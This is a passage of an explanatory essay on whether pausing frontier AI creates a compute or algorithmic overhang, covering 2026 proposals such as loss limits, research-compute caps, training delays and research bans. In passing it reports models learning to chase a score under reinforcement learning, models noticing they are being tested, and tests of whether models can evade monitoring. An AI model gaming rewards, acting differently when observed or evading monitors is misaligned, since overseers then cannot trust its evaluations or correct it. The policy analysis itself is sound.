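The jump also requires the limit to disappear quickly. Stein-Perlman thinks this is plausible but far from inevitable. A law might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might panic over a rival's progress and repeal it. He suggests planning in advance how the limit will end, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety tests.

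Belrose doubts that politicians would manage a careful phase-out, and adds that even a gradual one makes legal compute grow faster than it naturally would have. This is true of any schedule that returns to the old trend. After the two-year pause in the table, a four-year phase-out would require runs to grow about 11-fold a year rather than fivefold. But a government could instead let the ceiling rise fivefold a year, so that development resumes at its old pace and the overhang stays unused.

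A critic in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that pausing and then removing every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely, but disputed that anyone was proposing this. The open letter supports that objection. Its signatories wanted companies to spend the six months writing safety rules for outside experts to audit, and governments to set up regulators that would track large pools of computing power.

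An overhang can be a problem even for a pause that nobody intends to end, because someone may break it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to stop advancing AI while their compute keeps growing. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. After two years it would need only 5.7, because it would have far more chips. The other country therefore has less and less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. These figures come from assumed payoffs, but the time to respond shrinks as long as chips keep accumulating.

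### Looking for overhang in other technologies

If pauses in a technology's progress tend to end in jumps, there should be historical examples. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023). He went through a database with 135 entries on the cost and output of various technologies, along with 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. A qualifying example had to show steady growth, then a pause, then unusually rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause also had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the recovery had to come from inputs that had improved during the pause.

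The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other purposes, and made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast over the next two years. It then stalled again without quite reaching the pre-war trend. Few people were trying to break the record, and even the most expensive cars built for it cost only tens of millions of dollars. If the record had been economically important, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car much sooner.

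Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, because their capacity grew steadily, paused, and then rose quickly back to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause. The fourth generation of cable took longer to arrive because it needed three important design changes at once, while most generations needed one. The case therefore doesn't show what happens when a government stops a technology and then releases it.

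Prohibition is closer in that respect. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while American industry improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

He concludes that there are no good examples, and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. One reason he gives is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists halted all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference the following year. A ban also sends investors and students elsewhere, and they may be slow to return.

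Supporters of the overhang argument can reply that AI is unusual because its main input gets cheaper so quickly. Cars, cables and whisky had no comparable input. The land speed record is the one case where a much better input appeared during an externally caused pause, and progress afterwards was very fast. The several hundred graphs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most contain no such pause and so can't show what follows one. Heninger's search is a good reason not to treat a jump as the normal outcome after a pause, but it hardly tests the special circumstances of AI.

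### Less demand for chips, more time

Heninger also questions whether chips would keep improving during a pause. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a pause would reduce the incentive to design and make better ones. Other critics of the overhang argument expect that lower demand from the leading developers would also reduce investment in chip factories, data centres and research, and that fewer people would enter the field. Many of these projects have to happen one after another, so developers might take nearly as long to work through an overhang as they would have taken to make the same progress without a pause.

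Demand for chips would fall less if a pause covered only the largest training runs, because companies could still buy chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Companies also order chips and plan factories years in advance. The objection is therefore weak against a six-month pause and stronger against a pause of five or ten years, particularly if investors expect it to last.

The same critics argue that a jump in capabilities after a pause may be no worse than never pausing. Suppose that without a pause, models would become advanced enough in two years to teach safety researchers something important, and would become dangerous in four. A two-year pause followed by an instant and complete catch-up would not change either date, so researchers would still have two years with the advanced models. A three-year pause with the same catch-up would leave them only one year. But if developers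 recovered only half the lost time, the three-year pause would move the dates to three and a half and five and a half years, and researchers would still have two years between them.

If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in a year, a two-year pause delays it by at least a year, however fast progress is afterwards. An overhang does harm only if developers use it up so quickly that they skip a period in which people would have learned a lot. Belrose thinks this period matters enormously because good alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend) depends on testing ideas on strong models. People who expect to learn less from such tests have less reason to fear rapid progress after a pause.

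### Two models of the danger

Maxime Riché tried to put the backfire argument into mathematics in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. Capability in this model is the sum of three logarithms, for money spent, computing power per dollar and software efficiency. Each has a fixed reserve of possible improvement, which is its overhang. When capability crosses a fixed threshold, equivalent to 10³⁶ FLOP, AI systems take over research and use up what remains much faster than people did:

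speed of takeoff = sum over the three reserves of (original size × share left × rate of use)

Because the threshold is fixed, less progress in one input means that AI needs more from the others to reach it. Suppose reaching it takes six more orders of magnitude. If software would normally supply three of them but a pause in software research holds it to one, chips and money have to supply the other five. That leaves two extra orders of magnitude of software improvement for the automated researchers to make, which they can do quickly because new software needs no new factories. More money also means a larger training cluster, which can run more of these researchers once training is over. Riché assumes that a hundredfold larger budget allows ten times as many copies and makes software research about three times as fast.

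In the main example, developers use up the spending reserve three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. If the extra copies have no effect, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. Riché chose several parameters arbitrarily and calls these numbers illustrative.

The example is about faster spending, and Riché infers that a pause in software research would have a similar effect. The open letter instead asked for a limit on large training runs, which would hold back spending per run while software research continued. By the model's logic, AI that reached the threshold under such a limit would have less software improvement left to use up and would take off more slowly. The model is therefore an argument against pausing research, but if anything it supports capping training runs. It also treats the spending reserve as fixed, although,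 as a commenter objected, that reserve grows as the world buys more AI chips. If the cap ended just before the threshold, those chips could produce the jump that Belrose fears.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how the timing of a pause affects risk. The scenario is an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe, both figures taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. Gan attributes part of the risk to having an AI system of a given ability in use, and this part grows with the time spent at that level. The rest comes from each step to a stronger system.

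If developers pause for the first 12 months and learn nothing about safety, they come back with four times the compute, so they do research twice as fast at any given level of capability. By Gan's equations, they then finish in about 11 months instead of 18, so takeoff ends about five months later than it would without a pause. The delay would be 12 months if progress resumed at the old rate and zero if developers caught up fully.

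In this model the catch-up makes the pause safer. Waiting adds little risk because the early models are not very dangerous, and afterwards developers spend less time at each of the more dangerous levels. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A 12-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, since the world spends the year with a more dangerous model.

The result depends on the assumption that taking a step faster does not make it riskier. Gan attributes the condition under which it fails to *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). If doubling the speed of progress quadrupled the danger per month from new steps, each step would take half as long but carry twice the total risk, and even an early pause could backfire. This is the sixth premise of the overhang argument in mathematical form, and nobody has measured whether it is true. The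 model also leaves out any danger after takeoff ends.

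## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

By November 2026, many of the people asking for slower AI development worked in AI themselves. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to pace AI research, according to *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group published several plans, and OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive then made their own proposals.

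The 2023 open letter asked for a limit on large training runs. The newer proposals would restrict other parts of AI development, so each would let different inputs keep growing and build up a different reserve of unused capacity.

| Proposal | What it restrains | What keeps growing | What builds up unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss | Quality of new pretrained models | Chips, algorithms, post-training | Better pretraining methods and the chips to apply them |
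| Cap on research compute | Experiments, AI researchers, training runs | Total chips, service to customers | Chips that a company could move back to research |
| One-time training delay | Start of one large run | Chips, smaller experiments | A few weeks of new methods |
| Waiting period for new models | Help from the newest models in AI research | Chips, algorithms, the models themselves | Finished models that may not yet do research |
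| Ban on some research | Search for better algorithms | Chips, if factories keep making them | Chips, but few new methods |

### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. To calculate a model's loss, a developer looks up the probability the model gave to each token that came next in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate", in which the model gives some probability to "chocolate" after the first three words. The loss for "chocolate" is 0.69 if that probability is 50%, and 1.39 if it is 25%.

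The formula e^(−loss) also converts a loss back into a typical probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
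| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44.1% | |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 46.8% | |

All the losses were measured on OpenAI's internal code. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft got permission to test its model on the same text. The scores are from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

Pachocki writes for OpenAI that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once losses fell below 0.8. He expects more abilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability reaches 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down. He doesn't say what the first limit should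 be.

A limit of 0.70 would leave developers some room, but how much depends on the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach on this code, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows it. If the loss above the floor falls with compute at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern Transformer, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.4 times as much effective compute with a floor of zero, 17 times as much with a floor of 0.5, and about 160 times as much with a floor of 0.6. At 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, developers would reach the limit in four months if the floor is zero and in almost two years if it is 0.6. These figures are only illustrative because the measured rate comes from tiny models and other text.

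Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because they test on different text and split it into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a change in how a developer splits text can raise the loss per token without making the model worse. Microsoft suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's own curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible because OpenAI tested on little text.

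Unlike a cap on the operations in a training run, a loss limit also covers algorithmic progress, since a better algorithm only lets a developer reach the limit with less compute. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss to compute for this reason. But the reserve of unused effective compute also grows faster than under a compute cap. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, then after a year at the limit developers have 15 times as much effective compute as they may use in pretraining.

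### What reinforcement learning can still do

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He also argued that a limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes models capable. In the table above, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

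A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

Such a limit might even make models less safe. It would give developers a reason to train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing what its developers want. Kaplan's evidence, reported by IT之家, is that Anthropic's larger models get lower (better) scores on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because, as Kaplan acknowledges, the models have also become better at noticing that they are being tested.

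These objections apply mainly to a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. He lists progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure and asks for other measurements too. Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. The two seem to disagree mostly about how much to rely on loss.

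The AI Futures Project supports a loss limit but doubts that it would be enough alone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training could turn one of today's pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. Such an AI could probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

They also point out that companies could cheat by raising a model's measured loss without making it less capable. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that trained its model to predict several tokens at once, or chose data that happened to raise the measured loss. Auditors would need to read the training code and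 inspect the data, and might also have to train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

### Methods waiting to be used

Under a limit on loss, companies would still have reason to look for better pretraining methods, since whoever has the best ones will gain most when the limit is relaxed. A company could then quickly return to near the old trend if the limit were relaxed or if it broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues consider this algorithmic overhang a significant drawback of the proposal.

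The table shows how much efficiency could improve during a limit. The last column assumes that AI has tripled the rate of algorithmic progress, which is roughly what METR's central estimate for Anthropic implied after the adjustment for growing training runs.

| Length of the limit | Threefold progress a year | Three times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 1 year | 3 | 27 |
| 2 years | 9 | 729 |

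The large gains in the table are unlikely to be fully usable, because ideas become harder to find, savings from different methods overlap, and nobody could test the methods in a large run until the limit rose. Still, the table suggests that a limit that is fairly harmless at the present pace of research could lead to a large reserve if AI takes over more of the research.

Training methods can also leak, and they would be easier to steal than 100,000 chips because a method's description may fit on a few pages. The Chinchilla correction, for example, was little more than a new ratio of text to parameters. A company outside the agreement could use a stolen method immediately, while the company that discovered it would still have to wait.

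Anthropic has treated this kind of information as sensitive. McCandlish defended its cuts to METR's report by saying that revealing what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

A limit on overall capability would create a somewhat larger overhang than a limit on loss, because developers couldn't use their progress in post-training either. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well as the large runs.

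### A cap on compute for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI research by giving it fewer chips. From January 2027, a company could use at most 15% of its compute to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

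In one example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, with most of the rest idle or running safeguards. To meet the cap, it would move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work.

The company would log every job on its chips, convert the chip-hours into H100 equivalents, and sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Capabilities research includes experiments, training, preparing data, and running AI models that help with any of these. It also includes work that improves both safety and capabilities.

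Lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 4.3. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, this slows research to 52% of its previous pace if people do all the work and the cut affects only their experiments. If AI models do all the work, the cap also reduces labour, and research slows to 23% of its previous pace. Developers would be a year behind their old path after about 25 months in the first case and 16 months in the second. This calculation leaves out the feedback loop in which better models speed up research, which Larsen and Dean want to slow.

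Research would also speed up again under the cap, because 15% of a company's compute would be a larger amount as its stock of chips grew. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, 15% of its compute in 19 months will equal 64% of its compute today.

Under a compute cap, the reserve is working chips. A company that abandoned the cap could multiply its research compute by 4.3 almost as soon as it stopped serving customers. It would still have to do the research, whereas a company leaving a loss limit would already have its new methods. A compute cap therefore seems less likely to end in a sudden jump in capability, unless the company used all the recovered chips for one very large training run.

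An earlier AI Futures Project plan would have been stricter, requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. According to the plan, a company could get around such rules by generating training data before they took effect, paying another firm to generate it, training on its customers' conversations, or passing off capabilities research as safety research.

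The AI Futures Project would discourage that last trick by making companies publish nearly all results from the safety share. Any gain in capabilities would then help their competitors as much as themselves. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

Some of the reporting may happen even without a cap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things that would help the public follow AI development: how labs allocate compute, how much of the research AI does, and how AI agents are overseen.

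### A six-week delay and a repeated wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks, and the company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei recommended that US law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

Lifland reports that the two measures have very different effects in the AI Futures Project's model. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A 14-day wait that applied throughout the takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to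 five months. These figures are the middle of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait assume a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

Research doesn't stop during either measure, so developers lose only the extra speed that a newer model would have given them:

time lost = length of the delay × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

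If AI doubles the pace of research in a year, as it may have done at Anthropic, research speeds up by about 8% in six weeks. Researchers who work without that speedup for six weeks lose about three days of progress, close to the result of the AI Futures Project's more detailed model. The delayed training run uses the new methods they find in the meantime.

A waiting period delays progress more because it applies to every model, including later ones that would speed up research far more. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and developing the next one takes eight months of work at today's speed. During each wait, researchers have to use the previous model, so they work at half the speed the new one would allow. The table gives the months needed for each model, treating 14 days as half a month.

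| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second model | 4 | 4.25 | 5 |
| Third model | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Fourth model | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 15.75 | 18 |

The 14-day wait adds about a week per model, or three weeks in total, and the 60-day wait adds three months. The longer wait makes the second model take a quarter longer and the fourth take twice as long. If each model made research 10% faster, a 60-day wait would add less than six days per model. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself could accept such a rule, because they would expect it to change little.

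The reserves also differ. At the growth rates used earlier, six weeks of research improves algorithmic efficiency by about 14%. If the developer also adds chips at the usual pace, the delayed run could have about 37% more effective compute than the original one. Under a waiting period, the reserve is the newest model, which a company could use for research as soon as it abandoned the rule. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that model would have 1.1 times the effective compute of the one in use with a 14-day wait, 1.6 times with a 60-day wait and 1.9 times with a 90-day wait. The AI Futures Project earlier suggested a nine-month wait, which would raise the factor to 7.6.

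A waiting period could last for years without increasing the overhang, because the lead stays about the same as long as AI progresses at a steady pace. The lead would widen if progress sped up. By contrast, the reserve behind a fixed loss limit grows every month.

Outsiders can't easily check either promise. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The article accepts that the delay was real, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

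Independent evaluators inside the company could check some of this. But Mowshowitz notes that AI companies have given such evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Restricting the research itself

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement that would restrict algorithmic research directly. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to enforce the limit. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. For example, a method for training large models on widely scattered chips would make secret training runs much harder to find. Lifland names the agreement, known as Plan S, as one possible basis for a deal with China.

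The drafters include research because a fixed limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If training runs could use at most 10²⁴ operations and efficiency tripled each year, after four years developers could train a model that would take 8 × 10²⁵ operations today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities steady, and it would eventually apply to computers that many people own. If a ban on research succeeded, regulators would not have to lower the limit much and the algorithmic overhang would stay about the same, but the stock of chips would still grow if factories kept making them.

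Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. Barnett's study suggests that researchers can invent many new methods on a few chips. Inspectors would need to know what people were working on, and a government could hide a small research group much more easily than a data centre.

Even honest researchers might not know what was allowed. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't precisely define capabilities research for their compute cap, even though they only need to sort jobs inside a few companies. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to separate safety from capabilities research, because companies know more about their own work and most projects contribute to both. A law that punished people for crossing the line between the two would need to define it much more clearly.

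A research ban would also restrict open inquiry. A strict one might cover the NanoGPT speedrun and university research that makes medical or scientific models cheaper to train. It could make AI companies harder to check, since outside researchers couldn't freely discuss how the companies' models work. The AI Futures Project's rule for safety research relies on publication, but under a ban, publishing capability improvements would spread the knowledge the ban was meant to contain.

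Supporters can reply that a ban would slow research even if some people broke it. Large companies employ many of the best researchers, give them more chips than anyone else has, and would have trouble hiding a big project from their own staff. This is a good reason to expect slower research, but the argument is weaker against a determined government, which could hire those researchers itself. Larsen and colleagues suggest a milder rule that would limit pretraining research at the leading companies. It would not restrict universities and hobbyists, but they could then keep finding new methods.

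### When a delay is worth an overhang

Nearly every proposal to slow AI builds up some overhang, so an overhang alone is not a decisive objection. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful overall only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

Some benefits of a delay last even if AI progress later catches up completely. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring during its delay, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated clusters. Better security makes models harder to steal. It should also make it harder to steal unused training methods, which is one of the dangers of the overhang that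 a delay creates.

A year's delay could also give governments time to agree on something more lasting. Larsen and Dean would use it this way, and they think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover by itself. Lifland goes further and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland estimates that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

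Amodei opposes a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. The AI Futures Project responds to the first argument partly by noting that slower American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer advanced methods to steal. But this would hold Chinese developers back only as far as they depend on American work, so a long slowdown in the United States alone could still use up the American lead.

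The best time for a delay is also disputed. The AI Futures Project would put most of the slowdown late in the takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research. That timing favours waiting periods, which have more effect as research speeds up, over a constant cap on research compute, which causes most of its delay early on. In Gan's model, an early pause worked better, because a late one leaves more dangerous models in use during the pause. Late delays are the most useful if developers can keep a very capable model under control while they study it. If they can't, they should stop before they build it.
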